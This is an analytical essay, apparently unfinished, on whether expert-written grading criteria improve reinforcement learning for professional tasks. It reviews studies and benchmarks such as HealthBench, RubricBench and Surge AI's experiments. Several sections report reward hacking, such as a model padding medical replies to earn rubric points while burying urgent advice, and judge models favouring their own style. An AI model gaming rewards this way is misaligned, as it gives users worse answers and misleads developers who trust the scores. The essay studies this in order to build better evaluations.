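Models can retain finished work in great detail. While auditing SWE-bench, OpenAI found that Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce the fix to Django's username rule, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier. AfterQuery accepts that finished work like this is on the web, but it also cites a result that seems to weaken its own argument. The Virology Capabilities Test covers things people learn in lab meetings and at the bench, not from textbooks. By AfterQuery's account, virologists averaged about 22% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44%. At least some of this supposedly unwritten knowledge seems to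 have reached the model through text.

AfterQuery says these fields need experts because knowing about a task differs from doing it. In a laboratory trial with 153 people who had little experience of biology, 5.2% of those with access to AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. This is good evidence that instructions can't replace practice in handling cell cultures, but much weaker evidence about drafting a contract, where the work consists of text.

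Records of how the work is done also matter less when a program can check the result, as with R1-Zero in mathematics. Missing know-how is a serious obstacle mainly where a program can't do this.

Foody's point about individual companies is harder to dismiss, because a firm's approval limits or preferred contract wording may not be public. But an outside lawyer wouldn't know them either. The firm could let the model consult its policy manual or train it on past work, and its own staff are best placed to judge which past work was good.

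### Outcomes and simulations as checks

Some professional answers eventually get tested. A biopsy may confirm a diagnosis, and a company may sell for about what an analyst said it was worth. Developers can avoid the wait by using old cases whose outcomes are already known.

But outcomes are a noisy reward. A sound valuation can look wrong after an unexpected recession, and most contracts are never tested in court. Medical records show what happened after the treatment the doctor chose, so they don't directly show how a different treatment chosen by a model would have turned out.

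A simulation can respond to whatever the model does. In 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, whose team, according to Foody, had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. In a simulated accounts system, a program can check whether an agent recorded a payment under the right heading. Simulated patients are harder to build, because someone has to decide how the patient would respond to each question and drug. That may well take a physician, although the same simulated patient can then be reused for any number of attempts.

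*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warns that checking the final answer may reward a procedure that would fail if the case changed. Suppose a model attributes chest pain to indigestion without ordering a test to rule out a heart attack. If most of the training patients have indigestion, the model will usually be right, and training will reinforce skipping the test. The developer could reward the steps instead, but would then need to know which steps a safe procedure requires.

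### Criteria found by searching

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, tried to replace experts' criteria with criteria drawn from documents. For each question, a search agent took up to ten steps to gather relevant facts, requirements and common mistakes. A model turned these notes into a list of short criteria, some for things an answer should include and others for errors it should avoid. A judge model then marked an answer on each one:

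reward = criteria met / total criteria

The researchers applied this to Qwen3-8B, a small open model that they had first fine-tuned on 1,000 worked examples of searches by a larger model. The 1,000 questions for reinforcement learning came from existing collections, and at least 400 were medical. In a separate experiment, they changed only the source of the criteria.

| Source of the criteria | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
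|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 | 73.8 |
| The question collections' own criteria | 73.2 | 42.6 | 54.3 | 71.5 |
| GPT-5, after searching | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 | 74.8 |
| Gemini, after searching | 71.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 | 75.0 |
| The model in training, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 55.8 | 78.0 |

(The first two benchmarks grade researched answers and long reports. The other two are multiple-choice tests of advanced knowledge.)

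The criteria GPT-5 wrote worked about as well as the collections' own, which Mei and colleagues describe as expert-authored. That description overstates the role of experts in ResearchQA, whose criteria came partly from published survey articles and partly from general knowledge. The result still counts against the idea that only a specialist can write a useful criterion.

The claim about efficiency is weaker. Mei and colleagues report beating rival systems with 1,000 to 3,000 training examples, while the rivals used 16,000 to 90,000. The 3,000 examples are the same 1,000 questions counted three times. The starting model also scored 69.9 on ResearchQA before any training on criteria, while the best of those rivals scored 67.1, which means that much of the lead came from the starting model rather than the new method. All the scores come from benchmarks, and no practising physician or other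 professional judged the answers.

In one medical example, a user who claimed to be a neurologist asked how to prevent another stroke in a 72-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat. The model wrote its own criteria, and those from the first round rewarded overlapping warfarin with a newer blood thinner. Standard practice in most such patients is to switch directly from one to the other. The second round dropped the mistake and added correct dosing rules, which Mei and colleagues present as self-correction. But the model had already trained on the wrong criterion, and the researchers knew which version was right only because they could compare both with published guidelines.

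Repeating the cycle too many times severely degraded the model. With a 30-billion-parameter version, the researchers deliberately continued past the point where they would normally stop. The average reward rose from 0.24 in the first round to 0.66 in the fourth, while the average score on the research benchmarks fell from 50.8 to 22.7. The model was writing fluent but off-topic text. One round earlier, an unusual number of answers had received either no marks or almost full marks, which was a warning sign.

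### How little professional work has a public test

Mei and colleagues could at least measure their model on existing benchmarks, but most occupations may have no suitable benchmark. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 benchmarks with the 923 occupations in the O*NET database. Only 208 occupations have a task that matches at least five benchmark prompts. Of the 18,797 tasks in the database, 924 (about 5%) meet that threshold.

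Mercor sells tests and training data for the kinds of work that the map leaves blank, and its rules for selecting benchmarks make those gaps larger. It excluded benchmarks that the best models have nearly solved and those made up of questions rather than tasks, which would rule out most medical exams. It also limited the number of benchmarks from any one field. Mercor calls the results provisional and acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look too low.

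The map doesn't divide the economy the way the argument for experts would suggest. It covers 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, 5 of 7 in law and 33 of 48 in business and finance, but only 12 of 89 health care practitioner occupations. Coverage is also uneven within fields. For example, the benchmarks include many tasks done by lawyers but hardly any done by legal secretaries or court clerks.

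Coverage also doesn't mean a program can check the answers. The map includes Mercor's own APEX tests, and some of their prompts are private. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, the original version of APEX has 400 tasks in investment banking, consulting, law and primary care, and a judge model grades the answers against criteria written by experts.

### Needing an expert or needing a source

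AfterQuery supports its claim about lay judges with an example from programming. By its account, OpenAI asked crowd workers to find bugs in ChatGPT's code, and they found too few to be useful for training. The example covers only one group working in one way, and AfterQuery doesn't report how engineers would have done or whether the same workers would have found more with better tools. At Skywork, the same annotators produced far more useful labels with the help of search engines and language models.

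A lay person could check some parts of an answer to the stroke question, such as the dose of the blood thinner apixaban. The usual dose for such patients is 5 mg twice a day. It falls to 2.5 mg twice a day if at least two of three conditions hold: the patient is 80 or older, weighs 60 kg or less, or has a blood creatinine level of at least 1.5 mg/dL. Anyone with that rule and the patient's details can check the dose, and so can a short program.

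Choosing the right source is harder. The user asked about guidelines "updated" in 2022, but Mei and colleagues note that doctors usually cite a 2021 guideline for preventing second strokes, and that more specific advice on this heart condition followed in 2023. A lay checker might easily open the wrong document, or apply a correct rule to a patient it wasn't written for.

Legal and financial answers also contain some claims that anyone can check and others that require judgement. A clerk using a database can find out whether a cited case exists, but it takes legal training to judge whether the ruling supports the argument. Anyone can compare the revenue in a valuation with the company's accounts, but the assumed growth rate for the next ten years is a matter of judgement. Omissions are the most difficult to check, because someone reading an answer line by line will not see a missing clause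 or warning. Even physicians agreed poorly about whether an answer had explained the risks.

### What costly mistakes justify

High stakes are a reason to check more carefully, but they don't distinguish medicine, law and finance from code. A bug in a hospital's prescribing software can hurt more people than one bad answer from an AI assistant.

High stakes also don't mean that specialists should do every part of the work. Mei and colleagues generated four answers to each question and went through the questions five times, so the mistaken criterion about blood thinners would have affected 20 grades. A physician could have corrected all of them by fixing that one line before training, instead of reviewing 20 answers one at a time.

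## What do experts add when they write the grading criteria?

Correcting one line about blood thinners would have corrected every grade based on it, which is why paying experts to write criteria is attractive. There is weaker evidence that experts must write every line themselves. In one medical experiment, a model trained with criteria that another model wrote from reference answers did about as well as one trained with physicians' criteria. But models do worse at noticing what a request leaves unsaid. Experts' criteria also contain mistakes, and a poor method of adding up the points can reward a bad answer no matter who wrote the criteria.

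### From a list of criteria to a score

Once the judge model has decided which criteria an answer meets, a formula turns those decisions into a reward. Mehta and Chen (2026), in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, used this formula for two of their five training datasets:

reward = (c + w·a) / (1 + w)

Here c is the share of criteria met, and a is 1 if the answer meets all of them and 0 otherwise. The weight w, set at 0.5, controls the bonus for a complete answer. An answer that meets 18 of 20 criteria gets 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6, and one that meets all 20 gets 1. Each of the first 19 criteria adds about 0.03 to the reward, while the last one adds about 0.37.

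The share c lets training distinguish between two incomplete answers, and the bonus pushes the model toward complete answers rather than nearly complete ones. But the formula weights all criteria equally, so an answer that leaves out an emergency warning loses as much credit as one that leaves out a heading the user wanted.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried two ways of making some criteria count for more than others. In the first, they gave each criterion a weight, from 0.3 for optional points to 1.0 for essential ones, and scored an answer by dividing the weight of the criteria it met by the total weight of all the criteria. In the second, they showed the judge the whole list, with each item labelled by importance, and asked it for a single mark out of ten. The single mark worked better overall, although it is harder to see how the judge arrived at it.

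Some requirements are better treated as conditions. Mehta and Chen's rubrics for tasks in a simulated company also listed things the agent must not change. An agent that changed any of them scored zero or less, however much of the other work it had done.

### How an expert writes and tests a criterion

Mehta and Chen work at Surge AI, which sells expert-made training data. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's experts write grading criteria.

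The expert first reads several models' answers to the request, then restates in their own words what the user wants and why, and writes criteria for that restated request. For example, someone might ask for help with their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. Criteria based on the literal words of the request would reward a list of beginners' vocabulary.

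Each criterion covers the smallest unit that is still meaningful on its own. If a drug's name and its dose were separate criteria, an answer recommending the right drug at a lethal dose would earn half the credit.

Next, the author grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the judge model gives the same verdict. If it doesn't, the author looks for ambiguity in the criterion's wording and revises the wording. Finally, the author edits the answer so that the correct verdict changes, and checks that the judge's verdict changes too. This last step catches a judge that approves everything, which would otherwise look reliable on a good reference answer.

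One criterion, for example, required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted the words "his heart" as a violation. The author changed the criterion to specify poetic alliteration, meaning repeated consonants at the start of stressed syllables, and the judge then gave the right verdict on both versions of the answer. For factual criteria, authors also include the correct answer so that the judge can compare against it instead of relying on memory.

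These tests check whether the judge applies a criterion as its author intended, so they can't catch a criterion that is itself wrong. An expert who is wrong about a dose will write that dose into the criterion and grade by it, and the judge's grades will match. This is one reason a second expert reviews the work at Surge AI.

For *ProfBench*, an NVIDIA benchmark (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), 38 professionals in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting wrote 80 tasks, each resembling a request to a junior colleague for a report of several pages. They wrote 15 to 60 criteria per task, gave a reason for each criterion, and spent 10 to 20 hours on each task in total. They were not allowed to use language models. Reviewers with experience in the same field marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage. Wang and colleagues present this as a sign of high standards, but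 it also means that a specialist's first draft is often not good enough to use.

Once the criteria were finished, experts rarely disagreed about how to apply them. When two more specialists in the same subject judged a sample of 1,127 pairs of answers and criteria, agreement was 0.912 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Experts usually agree far less when they compare whole answers, partly because they weigh qualities differently. With a detailed rubric, the person who wrote the criteria has already made most of those choices, so high agreement doesn't show that the choices were right.

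### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) does the same for medicine on a much larger scale. It has 5,000 health conversations and, as Mehta and colleagues note, 48,562 criteria written by physicians, nearly ten per conversation. OpenAI recruited 262 physicians for the project. A model writes the next reply in each conversation, and a judge model checks the reply against the criteria for that conversation.

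Each criterion carries points, which are negative for things a good reply should avoid. A reply's score is the total for the criteria it meets, divided by the total of the positive points available. Suppose a conversation has three criteria worth 10, 7 and 3 points, and a fourth worth minus 8 for recommending a dangerous drug combination. A reply that meets the 10-point and 7-point criteria but recommends the combination scores (10 + 7 − 8) / 20, or 45%.

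OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 67.2% on HealthBench in 2025. Comparing newer scores with this one requires care. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how training exploits rubrics, reports that evaluations of the leading models now penalise long answers on the benchmark, so a model could improve without its score rising above GPT-5's.

Writing separate criteria for every conversation is expensive, so a general list would be preferable if it worked as well. Dhole and Agichtein (2026), in *RubricRAG*, gave several judge models pairs of replies to HealthBench conversations, one written by a physician and one deliberately bad. The judges picked the physician's reply most reliably when they had the criteria for that conversation. With general criteria such as accuracy and completeness, they often passed both replies. The test was fairly easy, though, because a model had produced the bad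 replies by following criteria meant for unrelated questions.

### What models leave out of their own criteria

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared human-written and machine-written criteria while keeping the judge the same. From existing preference datasets, they selected 1,147 pairs of answers that were likely to mislead a judge. In many pairs, the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. Two annotators independently wrote a list of yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists. The researchers then tested whether several judge models picked the answer that people had preferred.

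| Judge model | Accuracy with no criteria | With its own criteria | With human criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Zhang and colleagues summarise the gap as 27%, meaning 27 percentage points. With human criteria, DeepSeek's accuracy rose by 27.1 points, a relative increase of 47%. Gains across the seven models compared ranged from 22.1 to 28.3 points.

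Writing more criteria did not help the models. Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57% however many sets of its own criteria it sampled, but reached 75.4% with two human criteria per request. The models were missing particular requirements, and extra attempts produced more of the same criteria.

One user gave only an amount, 120,000, and a period of 30 years, and asked what the savings would be. The human-written criteria required the answer to point out that the interest rate was missing and ask for it. The model-written criteria covered the accuracy of the calculation, so they favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3% over one that asked for the rate. Another user wanted a program to convert every possible database query from one language to another. The human-written criteria rewarded an answer that said this was unrealistic and handled a defined subset, while the model-written criteria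 penalised the same answer for being incomplete.

Using misleading pairs makes the gap larger than it would be on ordinary ones. More importantly, neither example requires professional knowledge. Anyone who has had a savings account might notice the missing interest rate. Zhang and colleagues call their annotators experts, and Mehta and colleagues cite the result in favour of expert-written rubrics, but most of the requests come from general chat, coding and science. The experiment shows that people noticed things the models missed, but it doesn't show whether those people had to be experts, because no group of careful generalists wrote criteria for the same requests.

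Even with human-written criteria, accuracy levelled off at about 85%, partly because the judges did not always apply criteria they had understood. In one case, the judge noted that an answer lacked the complete piece of code the rubric required, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

### Criteria written from a reference answer

The models in *RubricBench* worked from the request alone. Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI also gave models a reference answer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations, using different sources of reward, then tested it on 1,000 others.

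| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall mark, with no criteria | 23.9% |
| A judge's overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria physicians wrote | 34.8% |

The 1.1-point difference between the last two rows is too small to show that the model's criteria were better. But the test should have favoured the physicians' criteria, because physicians also wrote the criteria used for scoring. The physicians' criteria had no measurable advantage, which is good evidence that a model with a reference answer can do much of this writing. A company selling human data also had little commercial reason to look for this result.

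The reference answer helped, though a better model partly made up for not having one. In a separate comparison without reference answers, criteria that GPT-4o wrote led to a score of 34.2%, against 32.4% for those that the smaller o3-mini wrote. These models are old, so a current one might need the reference answer less. Repeating the experiment with a current model would be cheap and would show more about the value of expert criteria today than another test of human criteria alone.

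A reference answer is only useful if it is right. In an example from the training data that Gunjal and colleagues built, the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 over four hours to avoid correcting the acidity too quickly. The model that wrote the criteria made this an essential criterion, so an answer must recommend about 150 to meet it. If another starting dose would also be safe, the criterion marks a correct answer wrong, and if 150 is wrong for this patient, the model being trained learns the mistake.

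As with the missing interest rate, the model also copied other mistakes from the questions into its criteria. One chemistry question in the same collection was about how "immulcifiers" affect the way substances dissolve. The word doesn't exist, though the writer may have meant "emulsifiers". The model wrote a criterion requiring the answer to explain what immulcifiers do, rather than to point out the error.

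Experts can help such a model without writing anything new. Dhole and Agichtein found that Qwen3-14B wrote criteria quite unlike the physicians' when it worked alone. When it was first given physicians' rubrics for similar questions, its criteria became more like theirs and better at separating good replies from bad ones. *OpenRubrics* (2025) instead gives a model a preferred and a rejected answer and has it write criteria that could explain the choice. The pipeline then discards criteria that lead to the opposite choice. The person comparing the answers only has to judge which is better and needn't be able to explain why.

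### Does a model favour itself through the criteria?

Judge models may favor their own answers, and a model that writes the criteria can also do so by describing a good answer as one much like its own. Wang and colleagues point to DeepResearch Bench, for which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both the criteria and the reference answers. Gemini scored more than 48.5 out of 50 there on each of four scales, far ahead of the other models.

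On ProfBench, where professionals wrote the criteria, the same model scored 60.3%, behind OpenAI's o3 at 61.4% and GPT-5 at 65.9%. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the tasks differ and Gemini may have been unusually good at the first set. A controlled test would have several models write criteria for the same tasks and check whether each scored highest on its own criteria. Still, a near-perfect score on criteria the model wrote itself is poor evidence of quality.

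Models showed little favouritism when applying criteria that people had written. For each judge, Wang and colleagues took the share of criteria the judge marked an answer as meeting and subtracted the share that experts marked as met. A positive number means the judge was more generous than the experts.

| Judge | Towards o3's answers | Towards DeepSeek-R1's answers | Towards Grok 4's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
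| o3 (low effort) | +3.8 | +1.5 | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −11.6 | −9.3 | −8.8 |
| Grok 4 | +0.7 | +2.5 | +1.8 |

Only o3 graded its own answers most leniently, and by a small margin. DeepSeek-R1 graded every model's answers harshly, and Grok 4 graded DeepSeek's answers more leniently than its own. These results fit the idea that specific criteria leave a judge less room to reward a familiar style. They also suggest that people do more to prevent self-preference by writing the criteria than by applying them.

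A developer can also use experts' grades to correct the judge. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, gives the judge a few expert-graded answers as examples of how strict to be.

### Higher scores for worse answers

A model in training produces many thousands of answers and repeats whatever earns points, so it can find weaknesses that the rubric's author never imagined. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* examines this in medicine by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on automatically generated medical criteria, with points added up in the usual way. It then scores the model's replies on HealthBench using two measures. The first, coverage, is the ordinary HealthBench score. The second, which the paper calls appropriateness, uses separate criteria agreed by physicians to judge whether the reply gets the main decision right for the particular user.

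| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points for each criterion, added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| The same, with a lower limit on length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| The same criteria in groups, with points only for a complete group | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| The same criteria, with one mark for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its points | 35.0 | 36.8 |

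Training raised the ordinary score by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in a long text. In another reply, the instruction to call an ambulance came after more than 2,000 characters.

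The researchers traced this to the way points were added up. They edited the starting model's answers to 300 cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, and recommending a risky and unnecessary test did not lower it at all. A model that dropped the key advice and named one more relevant item would therefore earn a higher reward.

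Neither shorter answers nor different weights solved the problem. Grouping the criteria helped more, because a reply earned points for a fact only if it also met the other criteria in that group. For a possible emergency, one group might cover ruling out the dangerous causes and another what the patient should do next. But even the best version remained well below the starting model on appropriateness, because the groups' points were still added together, so long replies still earned more points.

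DeepSeek-V4-Pro, not physicians, scored these answers, so the exact numbers deserve caution. Two judge models given no criteria also chose the starting model's medical replies over those of the model trained on added-up points, one in about two-thirds of comparisons and the other in nearly all. The effect depends on the subject, since the same kind of training raised appropriateness in creative and professional writing, but the researchers could not establish why.

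The finding that HealthBench scores rose while the replies got worse weakens the evidence from *Rubrics as Rewards*. Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench scores to compare physicians' criteria with models' criteria, but criteria that lead to equal scores may not lead to equally good advice.

Physicians could say which omission makes the rest of an answer worthless, and the groups might reflect that knowledge. A model did the grouping in this experiment, so the results do not show whether physicians would have done it better. They do show that a developer who records expert criteria as a flat list of points loses some of what the experts know. A physician who writes "tells the parent when to go to hospital" and "suggests keeping the baby hydrated" knows that meeting the second criterion cannot make up for missing the first, but adding up the points treats it as if it can.

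### Mistakes in experts' criteria

Expert-written criteria can also be wrong, and strict scoring makes each error matter more. GDP.pdf, a Surge AI benchmark, has 100 tasks in which a model answers questions about professional documents. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion. Suppose each task has 20 criteria and 2% of all criteria are faulty. If the faulty criteria are spread randomly, about a third of the tasks contain at least one, and a perfect answer to those tasks may fail.

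Mehta and Chen had GPT-6.1 Sol and agents running on Claude audit the criteria, using answers from a model before and after training. The researchers excluded the 49 criteria that the auditors judged to be broken and had another 27 regraded with a clearer instruction. After these corrections, the trained model's pass rate rose from 24.2% to 31.0%, while the untrained model's rose only from 10.4% to 12.4%. The original scores had therefore understated the improvement from training by about a quarter.

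The audit suggests that models can find mistakes that experts and their reviewers missed, especially when the models have answers to compare with the criteria. It is weaker evidence of how many mistakes there are. A model may flag a sound criterion because its own answer would fail it too, and changing that criterion would raise scores for the wrong reason. A model may also miss real faults, as the AI-led review of SWE-Bench Pro apparently did. A specialist could identify any wrongly flagged criteria fairly quickly by examining only the 76 that the audit flagged.

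If no answer can meet a criterion, the model learns less from that task, because the criterion lowers every reward equally and, under the formula with a bonus, puts the bonus out of reach. A criterion that rewards a false statement is worse, because training then makes the model produce that statement more often.

### Writing, answering or checking

Whether a criterion needs an expert depends largely on where it comes from. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on rubrics, distinguishes criteria that come from the request, from professional knowledge, and from the way models behave.

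Writing criteria based on the request requires careful reading. The savings question and many of Surge AI's tasks need criteria of this kind. Business writing and scheduling make up 61% of the ComplexConstraints training set, and an experienced office worker could probably write good criteria for much of that work. Until someone compares specialists with trained generalists on the same requests, a developer has little reason to pay licensed professionals to write these criteria.

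When a criterion depends on professional knowledge, someone has to supply that knowledge, but they don't have to write the criterion themselves. A physician can write one good answer, and a model can turn it into ten criteria. Published guidelines can sometimes supply the knowledge instead, as they did when Mei and colleagues had a search agent collect the facts. A physician is still useful afterwards, to replace a single dose with a range of acceptable doses or to notice that a guideline doesn't apply to the patient.

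Criteria based on models' behaviour are the hardest to delegate. They warn against mistakes, so the person writing them has to guess what a model will get wrong. Gunjal and colleagues found that removing model-written warnings made no difference to training, and they suggest that good warnings may need human intuition and knowledge of the field. Surge AI's criteria writers read several models' answers before writing any criteria, which should make the guessing easier. Specialists can do this only once there are answers to read, and they may need to do it again during training as the model finds new ways to score well.

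This makes checking look like the best use of a specialist's time, but none of these studies directly compared model drafts corrected by experts with criteria that experts wrote from scratch at the same cost. Reviewing a draft is quicker, but a reviewer may accept a plausible list and miss what it lacks, much as near-experts changed their verdicts after reading a judge model's reasons. Asking the specialist to write down the two or three essential points before seeing the draft would reduce that risk and take only a few extra minutes.

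Experts' criteria can also be valuable for testing. The physicians' criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* revealed the damage because the model had never trained on them. A developer who can afford only a few hundred expert criteria might do best to keep them for testing and have a model write the reward criteria.

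## How much improvement does expert data buy, and at what price?

Reinforcement learning on sets of 900 to 1,700 expert-built tasks has raised models' scores by roughly 5 to 20 percentage points. Most of these results come from Surge AI, which sells the tasks. None of its experiments trains a second model on tasks from cheaper writers, so it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the experts' knowledge. The price is also uncertain. Estimates range from ten cents to $100 per example, and some kinds of task must cost much more.

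### Surge AI's gains

The smallest of these experiments used the ComplexConstraints training set. Mehta and colleagues held back a tenth of its 1,000 requests and trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on the rest. On the held-back requests, the model met an average of 73.4% of the criteria, up from 57.9% before training. A Qwen model about sixty times as large met 73.9% without this training. The small model also improved on two other benchmarks, from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model keeps track of a long conversation. The team ran the training only once, so a second run could produce somewhat different gains.

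For software, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters. The 1,700 tasks consisted of 1,000 changes to real code repositories and 700 jobs at a computer's command line. The model went through the set about once, making eight attempts at each task. The reward on a repository task was

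reward = g × (requested checks passed / all requested checks)

Here g is 1 if everything that worked before still works, and 0 otherwise. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 requested checks earns 0.25, while one that passes all 12 but breaks an existing feature earns nothing. Partial credit is useful on hard tasks. With a pass-or-fail reward, if each of eight attempts has a 10% chance of complete success, all eight would get the same result 43% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from them.

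| Benchmark | Tasks | Before | After | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

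The interval is the range of true gains that fit the results reasonably well. When it includes zero, chance could explain the improvement. This is true of three of the six benchmarks, including SWE-Marathon, where the 20-point gain amounts to four more tasks. The DeepSWE interval uses a public starting score. It excludes zero when measured against the team's own run of the untrained model, which scored only 26.5%. The six results are much stronger evidence together than separately. All six scores rose, and chance would be very unlikely to produce the pooled improvement, even with Terminal-Bench 3 and 4 counted as one test, since 4 is a revision of 3. The SWE-Bench Pro gain is also hard to interpret because OpenAI's audit judged about 30% of that benchmark's tasks to be broken.

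The third experiment separates the effects of different datasets. Mehta and Chen trained five versions of NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Super, each on one of Surge AI's datasets. They tested the models on twelve main benchmarks, then ran further checks, some of which gave worse results.

| Training set | Gains on the main benchmarks, in points | A weaker result from the same model |
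|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | SWE-bench Pro V2 5.2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 6.3, DeepSWE 4.7 | SWE-bench Verified −0.5 |
| Complex constraints | ComplexConstraints 8.2, AdvancedIF 7.7, IFBench 4.5, MultiChallenge 8.3 | Met an indentation rule in 33.3% of attempts, down from 56.9% |
| Office tools | AutomationBench 12.7, HANDBOOK.md 12.8 | Customer-support tasks 5.0, with an interval that includes zero |
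| Charts | Chartography 11.2, ChartMuseum 6.5 | Chartography without tools 0.2 |
| Documents | GDP.pdf 13.8 | GDP.pdf without tools 3.4 to 5.0 |

### Where the gains shrank

The software results were the least consistent. The interval for the gain on DeepSWE ran from −0.7 to 9.8 points. On tasks from repositories kept out of training, the model gained 8.6 points at medium reasoning effort, the setting used in training, but 2.4 points at full effort (interval −0.2 to 5.1). The gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1 also fell from 6.3 points to 1.6 when the researchers changed the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Some of what the model learned evidently depended on conditions similar to those in training.

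The models' starting scores may explain part of the difference between the two coding experiments. Nemotron already solved 86.9% of SWE-bench Pro V2, a cleaned-up version of the original, which left little room to improve. But it solved only 27.9% of DeepSWE and still gained less there than Kimi did, so starting scores can't explain the whole difference. Mehta and Chen do not report how many tasks each dataset contained, so readers cannot calculate the gain per task.

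The improved models also cost more to run, so a developer may keep paying for the improvement after buying the expert data. On eleven of the twelve main benchmarks, the improved models produced between 1.23 and 2.07 times as many tokens per attempt as the original. Kimi, by contrast, needed about a third fewer steps on DeepSWE after training.

Surge AI built four of the twelve benchmarks, and Mehta and Chen note that its experts also wrote the prompts and criteria of a fifth, AdvancedIF, for Meta. The 8.4-point gain on AdvancedIF may therefore partly reflect criteria written in a familiar style, although the ComplexConstraints paper had presented the benchmark as independent work with different rubric authors. MultiChallenge, IFBench and the coding benchmarks are better evidence that the training carries over to other people's tests.

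### What the trained models did differently

The Surge AI teams compared attempts on the same task before and after training. One coding task listed 20 requirements, and the untrained Kimi model built nearly everything but put two functions in the wrong place. It passed 121 of 137 tests, while the trained model passed them all. Narrow failures like this were typical, since the median failed attempt on DeepSWE passed 86% of the tests for the requested change.

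One office task was to send statements to clients with unpaid balances, following the company's standard policy. Before training on office tools, Nemotron never opened the inbox, where a manager's message set a minimum balance, and it sent a statement to a client who owed less than that. After the training, it read the message first and sent only the correct statement. Across all AutomationBench tasks, the share in which the model checked neither the inbox nor the company chat fell from 74.3% to 41.2%.

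These examples come from tasks the models newly solved, so they show training at its best. They also weaken the argument that models need experts for their knowledge. Mehta and colleagues conclude from the coding experiment that the model had learned "a way of finishing work" and already had most of the domain knowledge. It may still take a good engineer to write a realistic task and a test that detects the missing piece, but an office manager could write a task that penalizes a model for ignoring the inbox.

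How a task is scored also seems to matter. The model trained on documents gained 8.0 points on AutomationBench without having practised with office tools, but the share of tasks in which it broke a rule rose from 34.7% to 40.0%. For the model trained on office tools, that share fell from 37.3% to 32.5%. Its training had included heavy penalties for forbidden changes, which anyone who knows a company's rules could supply.

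### A test by outside researchers

*Autorubric* reports a training experiment by University of Pennsylvania researchers, who had no data to sell. The average score of their 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 0.756 to 0.795 on the 81 requests held back from training.

That gain is probably overstated, because the researchers checked ten versions of the model during training and reported the one that scored best on those same 81 requests, a choice that rewards luck as well as real improvement. When they generated new answers and had a different model judge them, the gain was 0.023, which could easily be due to chance. Scores on a separate test of instruction following rose slightly, also within the range of chance.

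All 402 requests came from AdvancedIF, for which Surge AI's experts wrote the criteria, so the data was not independent of Surge AI either. The experiment is best read as a small outside trial of Surge AI's kind of data, with a positive but uncertain result. Like Surge AI's own experiments, it compares the trained model only with the untrained one.

### The comparison with cheaper authors

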